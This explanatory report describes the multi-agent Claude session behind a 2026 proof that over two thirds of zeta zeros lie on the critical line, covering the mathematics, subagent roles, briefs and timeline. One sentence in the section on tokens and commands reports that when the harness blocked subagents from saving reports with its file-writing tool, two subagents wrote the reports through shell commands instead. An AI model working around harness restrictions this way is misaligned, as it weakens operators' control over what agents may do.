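# The 60-agent Claude session behind Anthropic's August 2026 result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function

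## The problem, the result and the software

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers with close ties to the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros (the points where its value is 0, apart from one well-understood family) lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, announced a weaker theorem, that more than two thirds of these zeros lie on that line. The previous record was five twelfths.

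An unreleased research version of Claude found the proof. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a first attempt that failed and a second in which Claude coordinated about 60 other copies of itself for a day and a half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a computer check of that proof finished without errors.

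### The zeta function and its zeros

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum also converges when s is a complex number whose real part exceeds 1. A standard procedure called analytic continuation extends the function, in exactly one way, to every complex number except s = 1. The function is connected to the primes because the sum equals an infinite product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. Riemann observed that the zeros of ζ determine how the count of primes below a given bound fluctuates around its smooth average.

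The function vanishes at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial, since their positions are easy to establish. All the others lie in the critical strip, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The imaginary part of a zero is its height, and the lowest nontrivial zero above the real axis has a height of about 14.13. The critical line is the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. Riemann thought it "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) that all the nontrivial zeros lie there. He did not pursue a proof, because his memoir on the primes did not need one.

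For example, a zero with real part 0.7 would require another with real part 0.3 at the same height, because of a symmetry of the function. Two such hypothetical zeros form an off-line pair.

Zeros can also coincide. The polynomial (x − 1)², for example, has a double zero at 1. Each zero of ζ likewise has a multiplicity m, and a zero with m = 1 is called simple. Every zero computed so far is simple, but the Riemann hypothesis concerns only the zeros' horizontal position and would allow multiple zeros on the line. The August theorem covers both position and multiplicity.

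### What "a proportion of the zeros" means

There are infinitely many zeros, so a proportion of them has to be defined as a limit. Let N(T) be the number of nontrivial zeros with heights between 0 and T, counted with multiplicity. It is close to (T/2π)(log(T/2π) − 1), which gives about 649 zeros up to height 1,000, and it grows somewhat faster than T. Let N₀(T) be the number of those zeros that lie on the critical line. A theorem that "at least two thirds of the zeros are on the line" means that for every ε > 0, the ratio N₀(T)/N(T) is at least 2/3 − ε for all sufficiently large T.

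Computers have confirmed that every zero up to a very great height lies on the critical line, but there are only finitely many of these zeros, so they don't affect the limit.

For the same reason, even a proportion of 100% would not prove the hypothesis. Suppose the number of zeros off the line up to height T grew like the square root of T. At T = 10²⁰ there would be about ten billion exceptions among roughly 7 × 10²⁰ zeros, and their share would shrink toward zero as T increased. The proportion on the line would be 100%, but the hypothesis would still be false because a single exception refutes it. Howlett makes this point about the August result in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* and quotes the Oxford number theorist James Maynard, who saw no way to get from approaches of this type to a proof of the hypothesis.

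### The record before 2026

*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) describes two lines of earlier research, and the August proof belongs to the second.

The first approach counts zeros on the critical line directly. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie there. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood then showed that their number up to height T is at least a positive constant times T. This bound does not give a positive proportion, because the total N(T) grows like T log T. Atle Selberg first proved a positive proportion in 1942, although his constant was small and he did not calculate it.

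Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974 with a new method. He multiplied the zeta function near the line by a "mollifier", a finite sum that damps the function's large swings, so that he could compute the averages he needed. Later work on his method consisted largely of designing better mollifiers. Brian Conrey passed two fifths in 1989, and Kyle Pratt, Nicolas Robles, Alexandru Zaharescu and Dirk Zeindler passed five twelfths, or 0.4166…, in 2020, so the record rose by less than two percentage points in 31 years.

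Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the 2020 figures as 0.417293 for zeros on the line and 0.407511 for zeros that are both simple and on the line. Alpöge and Furman (2026) verified Claude's proof and then put their names to the later version of its paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which uses 5/12 as the old record for both quantities. Lamzouri's figures are more precise, and they make Claude's improvement for simple zeros on the line slightly larger.

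### Montgomery's two thirds

The other line of research began in 1973 with Hugh Montgomery, who studied the distances between pairs of zeros. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, he deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. The same fraction appears in Claude's theorem.

Montgomery gave each pair of zeros up to height T, including each zero paired with itself, a weight that depends on the distance between them. The weight is never negative and equals 1 when the distance is 0. He then added up the weights over all the pairs. An identity called the explicit formula converts sums over zeros (the zero side) into sums over primes and their powers, plus some easily computed terms (the prime side). Montgomery chose a weight for which he could evaluate the prime side, and the total came to about (4/3)N(T).

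A zero of multiplicity m appears m times in the list, so it produces m² pairs at distance 0, each with weight 1. The remaining pairs each contribute at least 0, so leaving them out cannot increase the total. The sum of m² over the distinct zeros is therefore at most about (4/3)N(T).

For a zero of multiplicity m, the quantity 2m − m² is 1 if the zero is simple, 0 if it is double and negative if the multiplicity is higher. Its sum over the distinct zeros is therefore at most the number of simple zeros. The sum of 2m is 2N(T) and the sum of m² is at most (4/3)N(T), so there are at least (2/3)N(T) simple zeros. Montgomery and Taylor later chose a better weight and raised the constant from 2/3 to 3/2 − (1/√2)cot(1/√2) = 0.6725….

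The hypothesis justifies dropping the other pairs. If all zeros lie on the critical line, the difference between any two of them is purely vertical, and the weight takes a real number as its input. Montgomery's weight was built on (sin πu / πu)², where u is the distance in units of the average gap between zeros. For real u this is the square of a real number and cannot be negative. A zero off the line makes u complex, and the expression can then take negative or non-real values, so dropping those terms is no longer justified. Choosing a different weight does not help because, as Lamzouri points out, the argument would need one whose real part is nonnegative on the whole complex plane, and among the functions that qualify as weights, only constants have that property.

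Montgomery's evaluation of the prime side averages a finite sum over prime powers, and it holds wherever the zeros are. Farzad Aryan made this explicit in 2022 for the weight above. Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh then proved Montgomery's formula in general for the sum over all complex zeros. Only the interpretation of the zero side still depended on the Riemann hypothesis.

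The same four mathematicians then proved a partial result, that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line if every zero lies in a very narrow strip around it. A zero in this strip can be off the line by only about one fortieth of the average vertical gap between neighbouring zeros. The pair method had not previously given any information about the zeros' horizontal position. In further papers, Goldston and Suriajaya clarified the mechanism, identified the missing positivity as the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow "if RH could be removed from Montgomery's proof".

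### The theorem of August 2026

Claude answered that question by proving, without any unproved assumption, that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros, counted with multiplicity, are simple and lie on the critical line, in the limiting sense described above. The proof leaves the prime side unchanged and replaces the missing positivity with an inequality from linear algebra. Using the optimised test function that underlies the Montgomery–Taylor weight raises the constant to 0.6725. Anthropic reports this as an increase from 41.6% to 67.2%, rounding both figures down.

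The paper also gives a lower bound for distinct zeros, counting each zero once whatever its multiplicity. Distinct zeros make up at least five sixths of N(T), or 0.83625 with the optimised test function. Claude gives the earlier record as 0.6603, but Lamzouri cites work by Haseo Ki and Yoonbok Lee that had already passed 70%. The new bound exceeds both, though by less than Claude's comparison suggests. The theorem also extends to primitive Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of ζ.

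The theorem leaves open whether the remaining third of the zeros lie on the line. Claude derives a ceiling of about 0.682 on the proportion that any proof using the same information about pairs of zeros can place there, so even 0.70 would require knowledge about the primes that nobody had. More fundamentally, the argument cannot establish the Riemann hypothesis, because everything it uses is also true of certain functions that resemble ζ but have zeros off their critical line, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn functions.

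### The software

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model reads the tokens so far, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one and repeats the process. The tokens it receives are called input tokens, and those it generates are called output tokens. According to Anthropic, Claude generated 31 million output tokens across the two sessions, including the first failed attempt. By a common rule of thumb for English prose, four tokens make three words, so this would be about 23 million words, though formulas and program code need more tokens for the same length.

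A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to software, called the harness, that acts on some of that text. The model writes a request, for example to run a short program that computes the first thousand zeros. The harness runs the program and appends the output to the model's text. The model uses the output to write its next request, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a request. The accumulated text serves as the agent's working memory.

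The harness was Claude Code, which Anthropic sells mainly as a tool for programmers. It lets Claude read and write files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and start further agents, called subagents. A subagent is the same trained model running separately, with its own working memory and tools. It starts from a written assignment, or brief, instead of the whole earlier conversation. The orchestrator is the Claude instance that talks with the user, writes the briefs and receives the results.

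Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of one subagent, labelled E2. The orchestrator wrote E2's brief, and E2 worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes on the night of August 3–4, 2026. It produced 54 messages and made 53 tool calls (requests that the harness carries out), and it never used the network. The published record leaves out the "thinking" text that the model generates between its visible messages, so readers can follow what E2 computed and reported but not all of its reasoning.

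The remaining piece of software is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In an account of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic describes formalising a proof as converting its reasoning into a form that computers can check automatically. An author writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in Lean's strict formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library that contains a large body of mathematics, including the definition of ζ.

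One of the Lean statements that accompany Claude's paper is the limit from earlier in this section, written out for heights between T and 2T. In ordinary notation, for every ε > 0 there is a height T₀ such that, for all T ≥ T₀, the number of distinct zeros on the critical line between heights T and 2T is at least (2/3 − ε) times the number of all zeros between those heights.

A successful run of Lean is strong evidence only for the exact statement in the file. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for trusting such a proof: the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Software can test the last three, and independently written kernels guard against a fault in any one kernel. The first requires people who know the subject to read the definitions.

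## Who took part: one orchestrator, about sixty subagents and one user

Sumner was the only person involved in the search, which took two Claude Code sessions. He typed short messages to the orchestrator, and none of his text reached either of the two subagents whose records Anthropic has published.

### The first session

Anthropic reports that Claude generated and tried 650 ideas in the first session and that none worked. In Appendix C of the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, Claude adds that every candidate went through adversarial review, in which the reviewer tries to find the flaw in an argument instead of confirming it.

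Sumner opened the second session by telling Claude to resume the work. Claude replied with an assessment of 106 "survivors" of the earlier review. These were presumably the ideas, about one in six of the 650, in which the reviewers had found no outright error. Claude sorted them into four kinds:

- Some restated a known theorem. An argument like this can be entirely correct and still add nothing.
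- Others were equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. André Weil, for example, showed in 1952 that the hypothesis holds exactly when a certain quadratic form, now called the Weil form, never takes a negative value. Translating the hypothesis into a statement about this form is legitimate, but the translated statement is just as hard to prove.
- Others were finite numerical checks, which agreed with the hypothesis but could not prove it.
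- The reviewers had described the rest as "nearly tautological", meaning that the argument came close to assuming its own conclusion.

None of the 106 was even a partial proof. Claude told Sumner that greater confidence would not change this, because a proof "either exists on the page and survives refereeing or it doesn't". It then agreed to a second attempt on the condition that it would honestly report whatever survived, even if that was nothing.

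Press reports have merged the two sessions. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude tried the 650 ideas and had the 60 subagents vet each approach. In Anthropic's account, the 650 ideas came first, and Claude coordinated the 60 subagents only after Sumner asked it to try again. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) keeps the failed first run separate but attributes all 31 million output tokens to the work with the subagents, whereas Anthropic's figure covers both sessions.

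### What the sixty subagents contributed

A footnote to the version of Anthropic's post dated 10 August 2026 divides the subagents of the second session by their contribution:

| Number of subagents | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 2 | Developed the key mathematical ideas |
| 13 | Contributed ideas to those two |
| 30 | Tried to develop new ideas, without success |
| 13 | Checked the correctness of the arguments |
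| 2 | Helped to write the initial paper |

The footnote gives no names, but the two subagents in the first row are almost certainly E2, which found the argument for one half, and E2-pairs, which improved one half to two thirds. Anthropic published their transcripts as the record of the discovery.

By this count 45 subagents did research, and 30 of them contributed nothing to the theorem. Most of the research agents still returned something, which according to the paper's appendix was typically a precise explanation of why an approach stops at a known obstacle. A few found small new facts, such as slight improvements to existing bounds on the number of zeros in certain regions. Claude's running assessment was that the campaign had rediscovered the limits of expert knowledge "in a night" without getting past them.

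Whether a subagent "contributed" or "failed" is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a subagent called R4 looked for a mathematical object that would explain why the hypothesis is true, and ended its report with "NO VIABLE CANDIDATE". But the orchestrator based E2's assignment on one of R4's findings, so Anthropic presumably counts R4 among the 13 subagents that contributed ideas.

The breakdown also leaves out the orchestrator, which did some of the mathematics itself. On the evening of 3 August, it was writing a brief for a subagent to search for a number system with particular properties when it came up with a candidate. It asked the subagent to verify or refute that candidate instead.

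### How the orchestrator named the subagents

The transcripts that Anthropic published contain no complete list of the subagents, but the subagents' names help in counting them. The orchestrator named each subagent when launching it. E2's full name was rh-E2-pontryagin, where "rh" stands for the Riemann hypothesis, "E2" for the second in a group of seven proposed directions, and "pontryagin" for Pontryagin spaces, the mathematics that E2 was to apply. Another subagent, rh-C-dbn, worked on the de Bruijn–Newman constant, which is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

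The subagents' folder names explain some of the letters. rh-N6-bootstrap saved its files in rh-new-6 and rh-F1-structural in rh-frontier-1, so N stands for "new" and F for "frontier". R probably stands for "rung", because the orchestrator once described inventing a missing mathematical object as "Rung 4", and the subagent that looked for one was called rh-R4-object. The letters A to E seem to be just consecutive labels.

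Names beginning with rh-ref belong to referees. For example, rh-ref-R1-A and rh-ref-R1-B both examined the work of R1. In rh-ref-23-X, the "23" means two thirds. Subagents that followed up E2's claim have "E2" in their names. rh-E2-lit searched the literature, rh-E2-rederive re-proved a central step from scratch, and rh-E2-paper wrote up the result.

Some numbers are missing from the sequence. The orchestrator proposed directions E1 to E7 on the evening of 3 August but launched only E1, E2, E3 and E5, because it considered the other three less definite. A dropped proposal may also explain why there is no D4.

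### Why the published counts differ

Appendix C describes 23 research agents that Claude dispatched to work in parallel during its first broad search. But according to E2's transcript, when E2 started at 21:29 UTC on 3 August, the harness sent it a list of the other agents in the session, which included "main" (the orchestrator) and 30 subagents.

The two figures are compatible. Three of the 30 were referees, which leaves 27. The orchestrator had launched two of those, E1 and R2c, within the previous seven minutes, after the first search. Another, rh-R0-checker, was probably a checker rather than a researcher, judging by its name. Excluding these three leaves 24, close to the 23 in the appendix, although no published document lists the 23 names.

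The copy of the list that E2-pairs received at 08:39 the next morning had 44 names besides "main". The 14 additions were E2 itself, eight subagents that were checking, extending or writing up E2's claim, and five working on other things. So the orchestrator had moved much of its effort overnight from searching for ideas to following up E2's claim.

E2-pairs does not appear on its own list, and the orchestrator later mentions three more subagents: the referees rh-ref-23-X and rh-ref-23-Y, and a second version of R4. That brings the number named in the published transcripts to 48, which leaves about a dozen of Anthropic's 60 unnamed. Some of these probably reviewed the draft paper, since Appendix C describes further checks by new instances after the draft was finished.

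Sixty is a cumulative total. The lists include subagents that had already finished, such as R4, which left a report that E2 read when it started. Far fewer were running the two times the orchestrator gave a count, with five at 01:12 on 4 August and four at 12:15 that afternoon. E1 was running both times, the second almost 15 hours after its launch.

### Tokens, commands and computing

The 31 million output tokens give an upper limit for the average subagent:

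31,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 517,000 tokens

The true average was lower, because the total also includes the first session and everything the orchestrator wrote. Token counts probably varied a great deal between subagents, but Anthropic removed them from the transcripts, so readers cannot compare them. Anthropic's post also gives no figures for input tokens or computing costs.

The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands, an average of 40 each. E2 ran 48 and E2-pairs ran 20, so neither succeeded by running an unusually large number of commands. A single command could contain a lot of text, though. The harness blocked subagents from saving reports with its ordinary file-writing tool, so E2 and E2-pairs put whole reports inside shell commands instead.

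Many of the other commands created or ran programs. The subagents wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function. E2, for instance, tested its formulas on a table of 2,000 zeros that N6 had saved to disk. The machine had 64 processor cores but was heavily loaded, and some calculations ran slowly. E2-pairs's first test program exceeded a two-minute limit, and the harness kept it running in the background.

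### From 3 August to publication

The transcripts record the main events to the minute. All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August, 21:10 | Sumner asks the orchestrator for more ideas and directions |
| 21:25 | The orchestrator proposes directions E1 to E7 |
| 21:29 | The orchestrator launches E2 |
| 4 August, 01:03 | E2 reports an argument that at least half of the zeros lie on the critical line |
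| 01:07–01:12 | The orchestrator launches three referees to attack the argument |
| 08:24 | Sumner asks the orchestrator to reach two thirds |
| 08:39 | The orchestrator launches E2-pairs |
| 11:49 | E2-pairs writes down a proof of its key inequality |
| 11:55 | A server error stops E2-pairs |
| 12:03 | The orchestrator reads the saved proof and restarts E2-pairs |
| 12:07–12:10 | The orchestrator launches two referees for the new claim |
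| 12:14 | E2-pairs reports two thirds |
| 10 August | Anthropic publishes its post, Claude's paper and the transcripts |

Less than 15 hours passed between the launch of E2 and the report of two thirds. The published excerpts cover only slightly more time than this, so they omit more than half of the day and a half. Much of the missing time probably came before the excerpts begin. Sumner's message of 21:10 is number 756 in the orchestrator's record, which also counts tool calls and automatic notices, and the orchestrator had launched most of the early research agents by then. Neither the post nor the paper gives the second session's start time.

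At midday on 4 August, the claim of two thirds applied only to distinct zeros on the critical line. The best figure was still one half for simple zeros on the line and three quarters for distinct zeros anywhere in the strip. Claude drafted a paper with these figures. New instances of the model refereed it and noticed that the inequality from E2-pairs also gives two thirds for simple zeros on the line and five sixths for distinct zeros in the strip. The paper published on 10 August contains these stronger results. Three days later, Anthropic replaced it with a revision, also by Claude, that has a clearer proof and more historical background.

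### What Anthropic has not disclosed about the model

In its post, Anthropic calls the model an unreleased research version but does not give its name or size, or explain how it was trained or how it differs from the versions of Claude that customers could use in August 2026. The transcripts don't provide these details either, because Anthropic left out the field that identifies the model, along with the version of Claude Code.

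The hidden thinking is missing because Claude Code saved the session with empty thinking blocks, not because Anthropic removed it from the exported file. Each block still has a coded signature that gets longer as the model thinks more, so readers can see when a subagent thought at length.

These omissions limit what outsiders can check. Anyone who repeats the exercise with another model and gets a different outcome will not know whether the model, the instructions or chance caused it. Appendix C encourages readers to try something similar with "a sufficiently capable model", but describes its advice as "a sample of one". The totals of 60 subagents and 2,400 commands are Anthropic's own counts, although the 48 names in the transcripts make the figure of 60 plausible. The complete transcript of the session is available on request from the people named in the paper's acknowledgments, according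 to the appendix.

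## How the work was divided: research directions and written briefs

Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knew what parts such a proof would have. The orchestrator therefore divided the work by approach, giving each subagent a different idea to pursue alone. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a history that Claude compiled from the session's logs, lists all 60 launches and their outcomes. No person edited the history or checked the subagents' mathematics in it, so the outcomes below are as Claude reported them.

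### The first search

The orchestrator launched 13 subagents in the first half hour. Three were to push well-known approaches to proving the hypothesis as far as possible, but Sumner interrupted the session two minutes later, which cancelled two of them. Another three had to invent new methods. The remaining seven explored areas far from the usual research. N5, for example, studied how quickly certain curves spread evenly over a surface, because the speed depends on the zeros of ζ. Three of these seven directions grew out of Sumner's suggestions, including the use of Lee–Yang theory, a part of statistical physics in which the zeros of certain functions must lie on a circle or a line.

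A few hours later, the orchestrator launched five more subagents to measure how far existing techniques could reach, and a sixth to follow up on one of them.

According to Appendix C of the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, the subagents in this search had three standing instructions:

- Write an actual chain of reasoning.
- Test any proposed mechanism on control objects, for which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false.
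- Name the first step that is not justified.

The last instruction made failures useful. When a subagent identifies the exact step it cannot prove, instead of just reporting that "this looks difficult", the orchestrator learns what a later subagent would have to supply. The orchestrator also passed on the 106 ideas left over from the first session as a list of things not to repeat.

### How a control object exposes a false argument

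The best-known control object is the Davenport–Heilbronn function. Balanzario writes it as

f(s) = 1 + ξ/2ˢ − ξ/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + …

where ξ is about 0.284 and the coefficients 1, ξ, −ξ, −1, 0 repeat forever. Like ζ, this function extends to the whole complex plane. It also has a functional equation, a formula that links its value at s to its value at 1 − s. The functional equation of ζ is the source of the symmetry that puts off-line zeros in pairs. But unlike ζ, as far as anyone knew in August 2026, the Davenport–Heilbronn function does have zeros off the critical line.

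Suppose a subagent claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis using only the series for ζ, its extension to the plane and its functional equation. If every step still works when ζ is replaced with f, the argument also proves that f has no zeros off the line, which is false. The argument must then contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

To pass this test, an argument has to use a property of ζ that f lacks. The obvious candidate is the Euler product, a product over the primes. When a series has such a product, its coefficient at 6 must equal its coefficient at 2 times its coefficient at 3. This holds for ζ, whose coefficients are all 1. For f, the coefficients at 2 and 3 multiply to −ξ², or about −0.08, but the coefficient at 6 is 1 because the coefficients repeat every 5 terms.

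*An Explicit Entire Function of Order One with All Zeros* (2026) cites this example in noting that mathematicians widely regard the Euler product as essential to the hypothesis. In *An example to keep in mind when studying L-functions*, Conrey describes a more extreme series, which also has a functional equation and no Euler product but is conjectured to have no zeros on the critical line.

An argument can mention the primes and still be wrong, so the orchestrator also used other controls. One was a Beurling system, in which one chooses a sequence of real numbers as "primes" and multiplies them together to get "integers". The resulting zeta function has an Euler product, and one can choose the primes so that it also has a zero off the line. This rules out arguments that rely on the Euler product alone, since they would apply to this function too.

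A control function can refute an argument only if the argument's conclusion is false for that function, and it cannot confirm an argument. An argument that places some proportion of the zeros on the line may therefore apply to the control without contradiction.

### What the first search returned

None of the 17 subagents that ran in these two waves made progress on the hypothesis. Each found that its method could not work, that it had a fixed limit, or that it required a statement at least as strong as the hypothesis. N6, for instance, looked for test functions that would rule out zeros in parts of the critical strip. It certified one small patch at a height of about 10¹³ as free of zeros, but it also proved that its type of test function can rule out zeros only in a limited region.

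The orchestrator noticed that the failures had a common cause. For every incomplete list of the zeta function's main properties, some control object had all the listed properties and still violated the hypothesis. No control object violated it while having the full set, which consisted of the functional equation, the Euler product at every prime and the expected bounds on the size of the coefficients. These are among the properties that define the Selberg class, a family of functions for which number theorists already expected the hypothesis to hold. Sumner took the convergence as a sign of momentum, but the orchestrator replied that they had identified the obstacle without finding a way past it.

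Sumner then asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The orchestrator proposed a "ladder" of six steps and, with Sumner's approval, started work on all of them at once.

| Rung | Assignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Build a program that checks ideas against the control objects | It rejected all 106 ideas from the first session |
| 1 | Improve known bounds on the number of zeros away from the line | Three small improvements |
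| 2 | Settle an open question about Beurling systems | Settled for continuous systems only |
| 3 | Find a useful form of positivity away from the critical line | None found |
| 4 | Construct an object that would make the Weil form positive automatically | As hard as rung 5 |
| 5 | Prove the hypothesis by testing that object | Never reached |

The improvements on rung 1 came from R1, which recalculated a published table of bounds. It found that the program behind the table had left out a lemma that Roger Heath-Brown proved in 1979. Restoring the lemma lowered the bounds on three narrow intervals. Two referees confirmed this. The orchestrator judged it worth "a short note, not a paper", but nobody in the session wrote one.

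Few of the 23 research subagents that had run by the evening of 3 August influenced the eventual theorem. Anthropic says in its post that 13 subagents contributed ideas to the two decisive ones, but Claude credits them with less in its history of the session. It seems to divide the 13 into six that were useful to the paper but "off its proof path" and seven whose results went elsewhere, such as R1. E2 read reports from only three of the 13 (R4, N6 and F1).

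### R4 and the indefinite form

R4 worked on rung 4, which the orchestrator called a "moonshot" when it launched the subagent. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where a geometric theorem guarantees the positivity the proof needs. R4 had to construct a counterpart for the ordinary integers without using the zeros of ζ.

Within half an hour, R4 had shown that any construction of the proposed type succeeds exactly when the Weil form is never negative. Since that condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, the construction could not make the problem easier. R4 then measured how far its three candidates fell short. All of them depended on a single quantity, which R4 called a density of states:

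ν_X(τ) = (average density of zeros at height τ) − (1/π) Σ Λ(n) cos(τ log n) / √n

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to X. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The formula, to which R4 added a small correction, estimates how densely the zeros are packed near height τ, using only the primes up to X. A true density cannot be negative, but R4 found that this estimate was negative on 21% of the line between heights 20 and 1,000 for X = 100, and on 38% for X = 10,000.

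The negative values matter because an ordinary squared length is never negative. The expression x² + y² meets this condition, but x² − y² can have either sign, so mathematicians call it indefinite. It has positive index 1 and negative index 1 because it has one square of each sign. R4 built an operator (in effect a large matrix) from ν_X and found between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues, depending on the settings. It concluded that its space was a Krein space, where squared lengths can be negative, instead of the Hilbert space that a proof would need.

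The orchestrator reported to Sumner that rungs 4 and 5 had become one. It then did not use R4's finding again for twelve hours.

### Seven new directions

Sumner asked for more ideas at 21:10 UTC on 3 August, about 21 hours into the session. The orchestrator replied with seven directions, E1 to E7. It said they came from specific findings by that night's subagents rather than the general literature, although E6 and E7 relied mainly on published work. It launched four and offered to add the other three if Sumner approved.

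| Direction | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Look for a setting where a promising contradiction does not cancel | It always cancelled |
| E2 | Use the indefiniteness that R4 found to limit the number of off-line zeros | Led to the one-half result |
| E3 | Apply recent results from additive combinatorics to sums that control where zeros can lie | Unused |
| E4 | Deform the problem so that exact cancellations fail, then study the limit | Not launched |
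| E5 | Prove a law that R2a had measured numerically | A side theorem, unused |
| E6 | Look for constraints on the zeros in a trace formula, an identity between two different kinds of sum | Not launched |
| E7 | Compare a function that encodes the primes with random functions | Not launched |

E1's task followed from a near miss by a subagent called D1, which had studied functions on spaces of matrices where a zero of ζ with a real part between 2/3 and 1 should leave a detectable trace. If the trace had survived, it would have ruled out all such zeros, a historic result. But two factors in the formula always multiplied to exactly 1, which removed the trace. The orchestrator told E1 to look for other families of matrices where the factors differ. It told Sumner that the search was unlikely to succeed, but that success would be enormously valuable and the computation was finite.

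E5 was a safer assignment. R2a had taken a function, added a small multiple of a second one and measured the rate at which zeros left the critical line as the multiple grew. Two zeros have to collide before they can leave, so the rate depends on how often neighbouring zeros are very close together. E5 was to prove the law that R2a had measured. It succeeded, and a referee checked the proof, but the theorem had no bearing on the zeros of ζ.

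For E2, the orchestrator treated R4's obstacle as something to measure. Lev Pontryagin proved in 1944 that a self-adjoint operator on a space with finite negative index κ has at most κ pairs of non-real eigenvalues, and Mark Krein and Heinz Langer later extended his work. Each nontrivial zero of ζ can be written as 1/2 + iγ, where γ is real exactly when the zero is on the critical line. If the γ's behave like the eigenvalues of such an operator, then κ limits the number of pairs of zeros off the line, so an upper bound on κ also bounds the number of exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis.

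The connection to Pontryagin's theory seems to have come from the model's training. Apart from one unrelated use, the names "Pontryagin" and "Krein–Langer" had not appeared in anything the orchestrator had read during the session or anything a subagent had downloaded. However, a few of the 106 old ideas described the Weil form in terms of the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues, and the logs don't show whether these prompted the new idea.

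### The brief for E2

The orchestrator launched E2 less than three minutes after E1, with a brief of 6,135 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. The brief, which Anthropic published in full, begins by requiring E2 to put all its substantive reasoning into files, keep its messages short and save a first version of its report within ten tool calls. These rules protected the work against interruptions and let outsiders follow much of E2's argument without seeing its hidden thinking.

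The brief then gives E2 a reading list of R4's report, notes and code, and the reports of N6 and F1, which had both studied the Weil form. These files and the brief were E2's only sources of information about the earlier work.

The orchestrator then explained the idea and listed facts "to get right". It expressed confidence in Weil's theorem but less in a sharper statement, that the negative index equals the number of off-line pairs. It wrote "I believe this is a theorem", suggested, with question marks, that Yoshida or Bombieri had proved it, and sketched a reason.

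In the sketch, each zero on the line contributes a term |a|² to the Weil form, where a is a number that depends on the test function. This is one positive square. An off-line pair contributes a mixed term with two such numbers, a and b:

2 Re(a b̄) = ½|a + b|² − ½|a − b|²

The right-hand side has one positive and one negative square, so each off-line pair should add exactly 1 to the negative index.

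E2's four numbered tasks were as follows:

1. Prove that the negative index equals the number of off-line pairs, or find the correct statement in the literature.
2. Define a finite version of the index, κ(X, T), that depends only on the primes up to X and covers heights up to T. Compute it for X from 100 to 1,000,000 and T from 100 to 10,000.
3. Find an upper bound for κ(X, T) that can be proved from the primes alone, and show that it limits the number of off-line zeros.
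4. Try to break the idea.

For the third task, the orchestrator suggested counting how often ν_X changes sign. A sum of cosines can change sign only a limited number of times, and the orchestrator expected a limit of about C · T log X / 2π for some constant C. The total number of zeros is about T log T / 2π, so if C were 1 and X were the square root of T, the bound would be half the number of zeros. The orchestrator's larger goal was to find out whether this count could show that a positive proportion of the zeros lie on the critical line, as Selberg had shown by other means. It said that even a poor constant would be "worth a lot", because the method would be new.

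The brief mistakenly uses the same symbol here for the number of off-line zeros and the number of off-line pairs, which differ by a factor of two. That factor later became a central part of E2's proof.

The fourth task warned of the likeliest failure. A sum that stops at X overshoots near sudden changes, an effect named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. The overshoot might make ν_X negative near every zero, including those on the line. The index would then be about as large as the total number of zeros, and the bound would say nothing. The orchestrator set out three possible outcomes for the ratio of κ(X, T) to the number of zeros:

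- If it approached a constant below 1, a positive proportion of the zeros would be on the line.
- If it approached 0, almost all of them would be.
- If it approached 1, the method would be empty.

R4's report already contained a reason for doubt. All 79 zeros between heights 880 and 980 are on the critical line, but R4's operator had 153 negative eigenvalues there for X = 10,000, so those eigenvalues were not a count of off-line zeros. The orchestrator had noticed the risk and told E2 to compare the two numbers and compute "the actual index". E2 found that R4's operator was not a restricted version of the Weil form, and that the true negative index was zero in every case it computed. E2 reached one half by counting positive eigenvalues instead, a method the brief does not mention.

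The brief ends by requiring E2 to summarise its findings in at most 300 words, starting with a verdict labelled "PONTRYAGIN ROUTE VIABLE", "EMPTY" or "PARTIAL". The orchestrator specified what should follow the first two labels but left "PARTIAL" open, and E2 used it to report a failed method and an unexpected theorem. In the same instructions, the orchestrator told E2 that hostile referees would examine any theorem it claimed.

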